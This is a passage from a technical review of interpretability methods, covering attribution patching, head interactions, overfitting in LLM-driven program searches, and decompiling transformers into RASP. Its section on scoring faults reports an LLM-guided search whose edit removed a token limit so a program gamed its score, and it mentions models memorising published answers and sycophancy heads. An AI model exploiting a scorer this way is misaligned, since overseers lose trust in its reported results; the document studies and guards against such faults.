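| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 | −1.8 |

Unlike IoU, the gradient separates the first three programs and shows that attending to the wrong token does the most harm. It also shows that the first and third programs miss the head's own effect by the same amount in opposite directions, since one drops the attention to the subject and the other doubles it. A faithful program should leave the loss unchanged, so a large predicted improvement is also evidence against a program. One should take absolute values before averaging over texts, or harm on one text will cancel improvement on another.

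The estimate in the last row is suspicious, because if attending fully to the subject lowered the loss by 1.8, the head would probably have learned to do so during training. The estimate assumes that the slope at the head's current attention pattern stays constant as nine-tenths of the attention shifts, which may not be true.

Hayes and colleagues don't use attribution patching to screen candidate programs. The other studies described here use it to find components, not to test programs, so how well it would rank candidates is an open question.

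### Where the estimate goes wrong

Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways for the method to miss an important component. The first is saturation, which happens when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Softmax is then almost flat, so the gradient on the query is close to zero even if a large change in the query would move the attention elsewhere. An attention program supplies its weights after the softmax, which avoids the problem in the head being replaced, though not in later heads. The second is cancellation, which happens when a component's direct effect on the output is nearly cancelled by its opposite effect through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the overall estimate far too small. They address this by repeating the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time, which means 28 backward passes per text for Llama-3.2-3B.

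Curvature is the more general problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where δ is the change and H holds the second derivatives of the output measure. Doubling the change doubles the estimate but quadruples the main part of the error. For screening programs this is awkward, because the estimate is least reliable for programs that differ most from the head, and those are the ones that a second filter is supposed to rescue from a low IoU. Zhang and Wang also found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. Across three model families it was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, with almost no correlation between the two, so inspecting the head won't tell an experimenter whether to trust the estimate.

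They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Over fourteen combinations of model and task it ran from 7% to 69%. Estimating the curvature term as well takes one more backward pass, or several if the change is split into steps. Some of their results:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
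| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |

The correction can work very well, do almost nothing or make matters worse. Results in other studies are just as uneven. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, and found no significant correlation (r = 0.089). For one type of change, the estimate had the wrong sign.

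A filter can still work when its estimated effect sizes are wrong, as long as their order is roughly right. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 heads that matter most. But Zhang and Wang point to one head that ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by the estimate. Anyone using the method to screen programs should therefore keep many more candidates than they expect to need, and run the real replacement on those.

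Exact tests can also improve the estimates for untested candidates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the exact effects of 256 MLP neurons in a layer. Most were the neurons with the largest estimated effects, and the rest were a sample drawn from all ranks. They used the median error in that sample to correct the estimates for the unmeasured neurons. On Gemma-2-9B, this cut the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. When they took the correction from the top-ranked neurons instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled in one. Errors among top-ranked candidates are a poor guide to errors among the rest, which is also why rejected programs should be sampled at random.

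That sample can be small, since 32 neurons worked about as well as 128. Learning corrections on some prompts for use on others takes longer to save computation. Zhang and colleagues project that using past errors to choose which components to check takes 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to save as much computation as it uses, in the cases where it helps at all. With 200 texts, the passes would be better used for exact tests.

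### Heads replaced one at a time and together

Suppose each of 100 programs passes a replacement test by itself. It doesn't follow that the network will still work with all 100 in place. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of changing several components together is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. For two heads,

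joint effect = effect of head 1 + effect of head 2 + interaction.

Ten heads have 1,013 such terms, and no test of a single head reveals any of them.

Bad programs could pass if tested one at a time, and the clearest case is backup heads, which contribute more when other heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, three heads contribute heavily to naming the right person. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowers the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

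Such compensation is common. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it for whole layers of heads, where a later layer compensates when an earlier one is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds it for single heads across model sizes and families, but only imperfectly, so a single test usually still detects some effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that this is repair and argues that the heads involved already work against each other in the intact network. On either account, the heads' separate effects don't add up to their joint effect.

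Interactions can also make the joint effect smaller. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating six of them together had 17 to 24% of the effect that the separate results implied. With ten heads, it was 96% for one kind of sycophancy and between 127 and 148% for two others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disrupting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small hurt performance on the name task less than disrupting just the 26 heads in its known circuit. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) fitted a model in which the effects of groups of heads add, and it explained about 75% of the variance.

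Tests of single components are sometimes accurate. In the bracket-classifying networks, Li and colleagues ablated attention heads one at a time and all at once, and found the same trend both ways, though it was weaker for single heads. Good programs should also interact less than bad ones. To second order, the interaction between two replacements depends on the product of the changes they cause, so halving both changes cuts it to about a quarter.

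Testing several heads together takes no more compute than testing one, because a single forward pass can include any number of replaced heads. The difficulty is choosing which sets to test, since testing all 225,456 pairs on 200 texts would take about 45 million passes. Hayes and colleagues test one sequence of sets, adding heads in order of IoU. If two heads do the same job and come 10th and 200th in that order, the damage appears only when the 200th is replaced, even if the 10th has the bad program. Testing random sets avoids this problem. Kramár and colleagues describe patching many random subsets of components, then comparing the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average of those that don't. For programs, testing 100 random sets of heads on 200 texts would take 20,000 passes and give a rough estimate of the effect of replacing each head when others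 are also replaced.

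## How search overfits the score

Testing thousands of candidates has another cost besides compute, because a larger search gives a bad program more chances to come out on top. Filters that hide failures and alignment maps flexible enough to fit almost any program, both described earlier, are part of the problem. A program can also get the highest score without describing the component in any of these ways:

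1. It was lucky on the texts in the test.
2. The score rewards something other than a correct description.
3. The scoring code has a fault that the program exploits.
4. The language model that proposed the program already knew the published answer.

More test data cures only luck. The other problems are the same on every text, so another thousand sentences would reproduce them.

### Luck among many candidates

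Suppose a search tests 704 worthless programs, one for each head in TinyLlama, and each agrees with the network on half of all interchange interventions. In a test of 20 interventions, each program has about a 1 in 780 chance of agreeing on 17 or more. If the programs' errors are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one program does this. The search would then report an IIA of at least 85% for a program whose true IIA is 50%.

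Statistics puts a limit on this effect. Let a program receive a score between 0 and 1 on each of m independently chosen texts. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the chance that its average is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). With k programs, the chance that any average is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

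t = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2m) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k averages are within t of their true values, including the winner's. For δ = 0.05:

| Candidates (k) | t with 200 texts | t with 2,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 144 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 704 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Because k is inside a logarithm, extra candidates add little uncertainty. Reducing t to 0.05 takes about 740 texts for one program and about 2,050 for 704 programs, which is less than three times as many.

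The formula covers the worst case, and the typical effect is smaller. If a program's IoU varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 200 texts has a standard error of 0.014. The top scorer among 704 equally good programs would then score about three standard errors, or 0.04, above their average by chance.

Luck matters more when the tests are small and noisy. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied searches for programs that organise calls to a language model to solve mathematics competition problems. The searches chose their winners on the 2024 problems, with three runs per problem. On the 2025 problems, the winners' accuracy was more than 10% lower. The 2025 problems were probably harder, but asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, a simple method that involved no search, lost only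 about 5%. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winners ten times on the 2024 problems, their accuracy was also lower than it had been during the searches, which harder problems can't explain.

The programs in those searches call a language model, so their scores change from run to run. A program for an attention head usually returns the same pattern each time it runs on the same text, so rerunning it adds no information. Its score can still be high by chance, but only because of which texts were chosen, so checking it requires new texts.

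### A guarantee and its main condition

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, use the same kind of bound to justify a search very like the one for attention heads. A language model sees some labelled examples and proposes k programs. A separate validation set of m examples decides between them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error of the chosen program ≤ ε + 2√( ln(4k/δ) / (2m) )

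Here ε is an error rate that the user would accept, and k must be large enough that at least one proposal probably achieves this rate. If one proposal in ten is that good, this takes 36 proposals at δ = 0.05. The square root is doubled because the winner's measured error may be too low while a better program's is too high. The 4 replaces the earlier 2 because half of δ covers the risk that no proposal achieves ε.

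In the experiments, the model saw 100 examples and proposed up to five programs, and another 100 examples were used to select the best one. At these sizes the second term is 0.35, so the guarantee is very weak. The programs did far better than it requires. With GPT-5-Thinking and access to tools, they were 100% accurate on 10 of 13 tasks, such as recognising primes of up to 100 digits. Accuracy was measured on another 10,000 examples that weren't used to propose or select programs, enough to estimate a finished program's accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points.

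One of the tasks was practically impossible because the label depended on the output of a cryptographic function. On average, the best of five programs that guess at random would score about 56% on 100 validation examples. The chosen program scored 50.1% on the 10,000 test examples.

The guarantee requires each proposal to depend only on the examples that the model saw. Singhal and colleagues never pass validation scores back to the language model, but many program searches tell the model how its last attempt scored and ask for a better one. The validation texts then influence what the model proposes, and counting the candidates no longer gives the right k.

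Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analyse this problem for data analysis in general. In one argument, they count the possible sequences of feedback instead of the programs. Suppose each round of refinement returns a score with two decimals, so about 100 values are possible. After ten rounds there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible histories, and a bound has to cover all of them because each could lead the language model to a different final program. With k = 10²⁰, the formula for 200 texts gives t = 0.35, although the search has scored only about ten programs. If each round returns only "better" or "not better", there are 2¹⁰ histories and t is 0.16.

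These figures are again a worst case, because a language model that sees only a score can't easily work out which features of the test texts to exploit. If the feedback includes the texts themselves, it carries much more information, and the number of possible feedback histories is practically unlimited.

Hayes and colleagues revise each head's leading program only once. They show the language model the program's best and worst examples next to the real attention patterns, then use held-out text to choose between the old version and the new one. This is safe if the examples don't come from the held-out text. For future work, they propose several rounds of refinement with stronger feedback, which would need more care.

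There is some evidence that long searches overfit in practice. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined systems that repeatedly edit programs to raise a score. On programming-contest problems, the systems saw only a public score. When Pelleriti and colleagues scored the programs on the contest's private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system's changes gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another's lost 1,610 despite improving the public score. The percentages are rough because there were only 30 combinations of run and problem.

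Dwork and colleagues describe an algorithm that lets researchers keep using the same held-out data. It compares a hypothesis's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a number with random noise added. It can handle a very large number of questions, as long as not too many of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests using such tools to generate hypotheses on one set of data, then confirming them on another before publication. For attention heads, new data is easy to get because the network can process any text, so drawing a fresh sample for the final score is simpler.

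### A score that rewards the wrong thing

Hayes and colleagues found that the best program for a head was almost always one written for another head (95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama). They didn't run this comparison for Llama-3.2-3B.

In TinyLlama, some other program beat the head's own for 99.9% of the 704 heads, leaving one head whose own program was the best. One is also the number expected by chance if the programs were unrelated to the heads they were written for. In GPT-2, six of the 144 heads kept their own program, compared with one expected by chance. A program written from a head's own attention patterns was therefore hardly more likely to be the best for that head than any other program in the library.

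The heads' own programs lost by a wide margin. In TinyLlama, choosing from the whole library raised the mean IoU from 0.28 to 0.67. These scores imply that, on average, the heads' own programs misplaced at least 56% of the attention and the winning programs at least 20%. Luck explains little of this gain, because picking the best of 704 equally good programs would typically add only a few hundredths to the mean IoU.

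Hayes and colleagues conclude that some of the programs are general enough to approximate several heads. This is plausible because many heads in a model do similar work, such as attending to the previous token, and the cleanest program for that work may have been written for any one of them. Programs written by a language model also contain bugs, so borrowing a working version from another head could help a lot.

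The alternative is that choosing from a large library by IoU favours programs that score well even if they describe the head badly. In the earlier example of a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and 0.1 on the subject, a program that always attends to the first token scores 0.82. A program written for that head might include a rule for finding the subject but get the proportions wrong and score lower. Choosing by IoU would then replace an imperfect description of the head's job with a program that leaves out the subject, which would raise the mean IoU but make the explanations worse.

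On either account, a small number of programs would score best on many heads, so the published figures can't distinguish between the two. Hayes and colleagues use IoU both to select programs and to evaluate them, and present this as consistency. But a program selected because of a weakness in IoU will also score well in the evaluation because of the same weakness.

One test would be to score the programs again without the first token. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues prepare attention patterns for their agent by dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. In the example, the head's weight on the subject becomes 1. A program that finds the subject would score 1, and the first-token program would score 0 because it has no weight left. Rows where the head puts 0.999 on the first token need some care, since rescaling would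 turn the meaningless remainder into the whole row. Giving such rows little influence on the average would fix this.

A replacement test would be more decisive. For a random sample of heads, run the network with the head's own program, with the winner from the library and with the first-token program:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The winner does less damage than both of the others | The library contains a better description of the head |
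| The winner does no less damage than the first-token program | The gain in IoU came from the sink |
| The head's own program does the least damage | IoU selected the wrong program |

For 100 heads and 200 texts, this takes 60,000 forward passes, or 20 minutes at the earlier speed of 50 texts a second. As with any replacement test, heads the network barely uses would provide no evidence either way.

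Until someone runs this test, the most likely answer is that each explanation fits some heads. Hayes and colleagues believe the heads with the highest IoU are largely attention sinks, so the alternative account probably holds for those. Shared jobs are a reasonable explanation for heads with lower IoU, where replacing the head with its program works better than deleting it.

### Faults in the scoring code

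A bad program can score well on IoU even when the code calculates IoU correctly. A separate problem occurs when the scoring code accepts something its author never meant to allow.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case from a search for programs that save memory in language models. While a model processes a long text, it stores keys and values for every token, and a program can decide which of these to discard. The researchers had a language model repeatedly edit such programs and kept the ones that preserved the performance of the model using them. One edit accidentally removed the code that limited how many tokens to keep. The program then discarded nothing, so the model's performance didn't drop and the program got a very high score.

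Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the rules for outputs. A program must now return the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the text. The scorer marks any output that breaks these rules as invalid instead of giving it a low score. They recommend treating such exploits as evidence of a missing check, not as a reason to abandon the search.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a subtler fault in a mathematical search that used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs to raise a score. The goal was a function that assigns a rank to each stage of a geometric procedure, with the rank falling as the procedure goes on. Some early programs used an input that counted the objects the procedure had created so far. Because that count grows, a program can make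 the rank fall by subtracting it, without capturing anything about the geometry. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, their own large study of AlphaEvolve, that the choice of scoring program strongly affects the quality of what the search finds.

A scorer for attention programs could have similar faults. IoU relies on each row of the program's pattern adding up to 1. For the head with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a program that returns 0.9 for the first token and nothing else scores 0.90, while a program that puts a weight of 1 there scores 0.82. If the scorer doesn't check the row sums, a program can score higher by returning a pattern that no head can produce. Hayes and colleagues instruct the language model to make the rows add up to 1 and provide a function for doing so. They also give a score of zero to programs that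 aren't well formed, but it is unclear whether this includes programs with the wrong row sums.

Crashes can also raise a score. If a program scores 0.9 on half of the texts and crashes on the rest, its average is 0.9 if the scorer skips the crashes and 0.45 if it counts them as zero. Skipping them would let a program that crashes on every difficult sentence get a high score. Before the search starts, it is worth running the scorer on deliberately bad programs, such as one that returns an empty pattern, one that returns only 1s and one that crashes on long sentences. After the search, someone should read the code of the highest-scoring programs.

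### A proposer that already knows the answer

Language models are trained on much of the published research on interpretability. The circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John is among the best-known results in the field, and researchers often use it to test automated methods. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about this circuit without giving it any experimental results. It listed the heads by layer and number and described what each group does. GPT-5, which they used to judge whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit.

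Claude's recognition of the task was easy to miss because it never mentioned it while analysing the heads, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. It also got some heads wrong, although it could list them from memory. On another task, where it didn't claim to know the published findings, it could still guess an algorithm close to the published one. Researchers have studied few such tasks, and there are few plausible answers.

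To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent gets the real results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. If it were reciting from memory, its accuracy should hardly depend on α. Accuracy fell substantially once α was above 0.7, so memory can't explain all of the agent's success. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which Haklay and colleagues say could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret the results despite the noise.

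The head's pattern can be recovered despite the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right one of 20 tokens. At α = 0.7, the mixture leaves 0.24 on that token and puts 0.56 on a random one, so in any single prompt the wrong token looks more important. Over ten prompts with independent shuffling, the right token would receive at least 0.24 every time, while the 0.56 would keep moving. The flat part of the curve is therefore weak evidence for memory. How far accuracy stays above guessing at α = 1 is a better measure, because the results there contain no information about the head.

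The search for attention programs could have the same problem. The example prompt in Hayes and colleagues' appendix begins by naming the head and the model, "L0H1 of GPT2-small", and lists kinds of pattern to look for, such as attention to the previous token or the first token. If the language model learned something about that head in training, it could use that when writing the program. Removing the name would do no harm. To measure the effect, someone could give the model one head's data under another head's name and see which head the program describes.

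Memorisation does less harm here than in the agent's case. Haklay and colleagues graded descriptions by their agreement with published ones, so a model that had memorised the answers could pass without doing any analysis. A program for a head has to reproduce the head's attention and still work when it replaces the head. If it does both, it doesn't matter where the idea came from. Memorisation does, however, undermine the prediction that the method will work equally well on components nobody has studied.

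In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a search using GPT-5-Thinking and tools found a perfect program for deciding whether a number is prime. When the label instead depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, accuracy fell to 80.6%, even though the correct program needs only one more addition. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, it fell from 100% to 68.1%. The researchers emphasise that 80.6% is well above chance, so the model must be doing more than recalling familiar patterns. But the drop also shows that the search works best when the language model already expects the answer.

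### When several programs pass

A search can end with several different programs that pass every test, even with unlimited data, a flawless scorer and a proposer given no information. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation passed. Different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of internal states.

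The tests themselves allowed more than one answer. A poor search can't explain this, because Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate. Their networks were tiny, and larger ones may allow fewer answers or more.

A task used by Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, shows how this affects program search. The input is a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, and the network has to say whether every number appears exactly once. Here are two programs for it:

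```python
def by_sorting(x):
    return sorted(x) == list(range(1, len(x) + 1))

def by_counting(x):
    return len(set(x)) == len(x)
```

Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for the same task, four based on sorting and two on counting, that agree on every permitted input. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. A language model given only the networks' inputs and outputs could not tell which ones sort and which count. It would probably write the same program for nearly all of them, and its choice would reflect how people usually write Python.

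The networks do differ internally. Sun and Toneva compared their internal states on a scale where a score near 1 means the states are as similar as those of two networks built for the same algorithm. Networks using different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of sorting and counting networks scored 0.01. This method can show that two networks work differently without identifying either algorithm. Sun and Toneva also point out that the right algorithm must pass a causal alignment test, but a wrong one can pass too.

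The winning program also depends on chance. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and, for each one, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs typically reached 76% of the original score but were almost never identical to the original. This is a strict standard, since even renaming a variable makes two programs different. Still, anyone who plans to interpret the details of a winning program should first rerun the search and check which details recur.

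A common way to choose between surviving programs is to take the shortest. There is a good statistical reason for this. Singhal and colleagues give a standard bound for a program of L symbols, drawn from an alphabet of size |Σ|, that makes no mistakes on m examples:

error ≤ ( L ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ) ) / m

With 64 possible symbols and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error below 10% takes about 500 examples for a program of 10 symbols and about 2,200 for one of 50. There are fewer short programs, so it is less likely that one of them fits by accident.

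But this argument is about predicting outputs on similar inputs, and it gives no reason to think that the network runs the shorter program. Length in Python also has little to do with what is simple for a transformer. Calling a grammar parser takes one line of code, but a network would need many heads and layers to do the same. A head can easily learn a different weight for each distance between tokens, which might require a long table in Python.

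If no available test separates the surviving programs, the result should be the whole set, which LeGris and colleagues kept for each wrong puzzle answer. If all the surviving programs attend to the subject of the sentence but find it in different ways, the tests support the claim that the component attends to the subject but don't show how it finds it. Any input or intervention on which the programs disagree would make a useful next experiment, because the result will eliminate at least one of them.

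### Safeguards

No single check covers all of these problems:

| Check | Luck | Wrong score | Scoring fault | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts for the final score | Yes | No | No | No |
| An intervention never used in the search | Yes, on new texts | Often | Often | No |
| The same search on scrambled targets | Yes | Partly | Often | Partly |
| The number of candidates reported | Allows a correction | No | No | No |

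The simplest safeguard is to use separate texts for proposing programs, selecting them and reporting their scores, as Singhal and colleagues do. The reporting texts should stay unused until the search is over. If a disappointing final score leads to another round of search, those texts have become selection texts, and the next final score must come from new ones. To save compute, Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing all candidates briefly and then retesting only the best 20% or so on more data. They also recommend publishing confidence intervals for the winners.

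New texts don't help if the score itself is wrong, so the final test should include a kind of intervention that the search never used. If the search selected the program by IoU and replacement, the final test could be an interchange intervention on one of the program's variables. If the search used swaps of the sentence's subject, the final test could change something that the program treats as irrelevant, such as the verb's tense, and check that the head's attention stays where it was. The search could not have adapted the program to such a test, and a separate test also tends to use separate code, so a fault in the original scorer is less likely to affect it.

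Running the search on scrambled targets measures how high a score the procedure reaches when there is nothing to find. For attention heads, one could pair each sentence with the pattern recorded for another sentence of the same length, then rerun the entire search, including the prompts, the revision and the choice from the library. If the real search reaches an IoU of 0.85 on a head and the scrambled search reaches 0.80, the words of the sentence account for only 0.05. The other 0.80 could come from a sink, a rule about positions, luck or a fault in the scorer. Hayes and colleagues' controls, which use programs of the wrong category and heads set to zero, test the finished programs, so they don't provide this baseline. Their search cost about $150, which suggests that a scrambled one is affordable.

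The choice of what to scramble depends on the claim being tested. A head that always attends to the previous token has the same pattern in every sentence of a given length, so shuffling patterns between those sentences changes nothing, and the scrambled search will score as well as the real one. That is the right result for a claim about the words, because the head's pattern does not depend on them. Testing a claim about positions also requires shuffling the weights within each row.

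Finally, a published score should come with the number of candidates it was selected from. Hayes and colleagues report fewer than 4,000, from which a reader can calculate an uncertainty of at most 0.17 for 200 texts. The count should include abandoned runs and earlier versions of the prompt. Without feedback, leaving some out doesn't change the bound much, since ten times as many candidates would raise it only to 0.19. The number of times someone changed the prompt, the scorer or the programs after seeing the held-out scores matters more, because each such change is a round of feedback, even when a person makes it.

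## Programs derived from the network's weights

A search needs so many safeguards because it generates programs first and tests them afterwards. Someone who has the weights can instead translate the network into a program that does the same arithmetic, then simplify the program until a person can read it. This is called decompilation, after the tools that turn compiled software back into source code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to small transformers built like GPT-2.

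### A language with a transformer's operations

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Every variable holds one value per token. For example, if the input "hello" is split into letters, `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

A RASP program can calculate at each position separately, as an MLP does, for example by multiplying `indices` by 3. It can also combine information across positions, as an attention head does. To do this, it compares positions to produce a selector, a grid with a yes or no for every pair of positions, and averages a variable over the selected positions. The match is close enough that *Tracr* (2023) can compile RASP programs into transformer weights.

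A program's length in RASP is a better guide to how easy a task is for a transformer than its length in Python. Building on this, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues wanted to find out whether such a network really runs the short program, which the conjecture leaves open.

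Earlier methods extracted code from networks that are easier to interpret than an ordinary transformer. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state. Their system, MIPS, converted the hidden state to integers, built a table of the next state for each state and input, and searched for a formula that reproduced the table. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. MIPS is not trained on existing code, so it can't copy a published solution.

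Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer before training so that it could be converted automatically into Python afterwards. The resulting programs worked with an ordinary debugger and performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks from sorting to finding names in text. But training often missed perfect solutions that a person could have written by hand, and the larger programs were more like collections of separate rules than single algorithms. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another purpose-built network, the Discrete Transformer. Neither method works on a transformer that has already been trained in the usual way.

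### The exact translation

Real attention heads don't select positions with a yes or no, so Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, D-RASP (for "decompiled RASP"), with these operations:

| Operation | What it computes | Counterpart in the network |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | A score for each pair of positions | The product of queries and keys |
| `aggregate` | An average of a variable, weighted by the softmax of the scores | The rest of the attention head |
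| `element_wise_op` | Any function, applied at each position | An MLP |
| `project` | Scores for the next token | The last step of the network |

A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the entry for the token there, and `pos` encodes the position in the same way.

The translation works because much of a transformer's arithmetic consists of sums that can be multiplied out. The vector at position i starts as E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ, where E and P are learned tables of token vectors and position vectors. If W is the product of the matrices that make a head's queries and keys, the head's score for positions i and s is

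(E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ)ᵀ W (E·tokenₛ + P·posₛ)

Multiplying out the attention score gives four terms, each of which becomes a `select` line. The term for two tokens contains the matrix EᵀWE, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The other three terms involve positions. The head's output is also a sum of a token part and a position part, each an average of vectors, so the program stores the two averages as separate variables. Later heads multiply them out in the same way. The program keeps each MLP as a single function of all its input variables, because an MLP isn't a sum.

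The obstacle is layer normalisation. Before each head and MLP, the network subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, which stops the sum from separating. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can take its place:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β  →  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

They prove that if this swap changes nothing, the program has exactly the same outputs as the network, and a linear map recovers the residual stream at every layer from the program's variables. This is much stronger than behavioural fit because it amounts to a complete alignment map derived directly from the weights, without a search.

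In practice the swap slightly alters the network, and the program is an exact translation of this altered version. Huang and colleagues train the constants to keep the outputs close to the original ones, and they accept the assumption if at least 90% of the predictions stay the same.

### From 16 million lines to three

The translation quickly gets longer as layers are added. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer turns every variable into five: itself and one average per head. A later step applies a separate small MLP to each of the five, which brings the total to ten. Over four layers, the number of variables grows from 2 to 20,000. The number of `select` lines grows with the square of that number, because every head compares every variable with every other. A one-layer network with four heads takes 56 lines, and a four-layer one takes 16,201,616. By the same count, GPT-2 small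 would take about 6 × 10³² lines.

Huang and colleagues avoid writing all this out by pruning in stages. They first remove connections between whole components, then expand the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune individual query-key terms.

At the first two stages, every connection has a gate, a trainable number θ between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of keeping it. A closed gate replaces the signal with a trained constant, as in optimal ablation. Gradient descent then minimises

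KL(network ‖ pruned network) + λ Σ θ

The first term measures how far the pruned network's predictions are from the original network's, and the second is the expected number of remaining connections. A larger λ gives a shorter program with a worse match. Huang and colleagues try many values of λ and keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs.

The 56-line and 16-million-line translations both come from networks trained to name the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced both to the same three-line program. It averages all the tokens so far to get the frequency of each letter, uses the frequencies as scores and applies softmax.

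Most programs need more work after pruning. Huang and colleagues try to retrain each MLP as a sum of single-input MLPs, and then to replace these with simple functions such as "keep only the largest entry". They also try to replace the learned matrices with primitives, simple matrices from a short list. The identity matrix, for instance, makes a token attend to copies of itself. They retrain the remaining matrices to contain mostly zeros and whole numbers.

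Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps or sample inputs and outputs, so the method is less automatic than it looks in its neatest examples.

### A program that copies a list

One of the neat examples is a network with two layers and one head in each. Its input is a start marker, a list of numbers without repeats and a separator, and it has to write out the list again. Leaving out the rules for the markers, the extracted program is:

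```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits = project(inp=a2, op=(inp == out))
prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

The first two lines describe the head in the first layer, which stores the previous token at every position. Take the list 14, 23, 6, 9, and suppose the network has already written 14 and 23:

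| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| `a1` | start | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

At position 7 the current token is 23. The head in the second layer attends to position 3, where `a1` is 23, and copies the token there, which is 6. The network then writes 6 and repeats the process. At the end of the list, when no number comes out, the bias favours the end marker.

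This is an induction head. The program shows why the task forbids repeats. In the list 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, the numbers 6 and 9 both follow 23, so the program would average them.

### Which networks give programs

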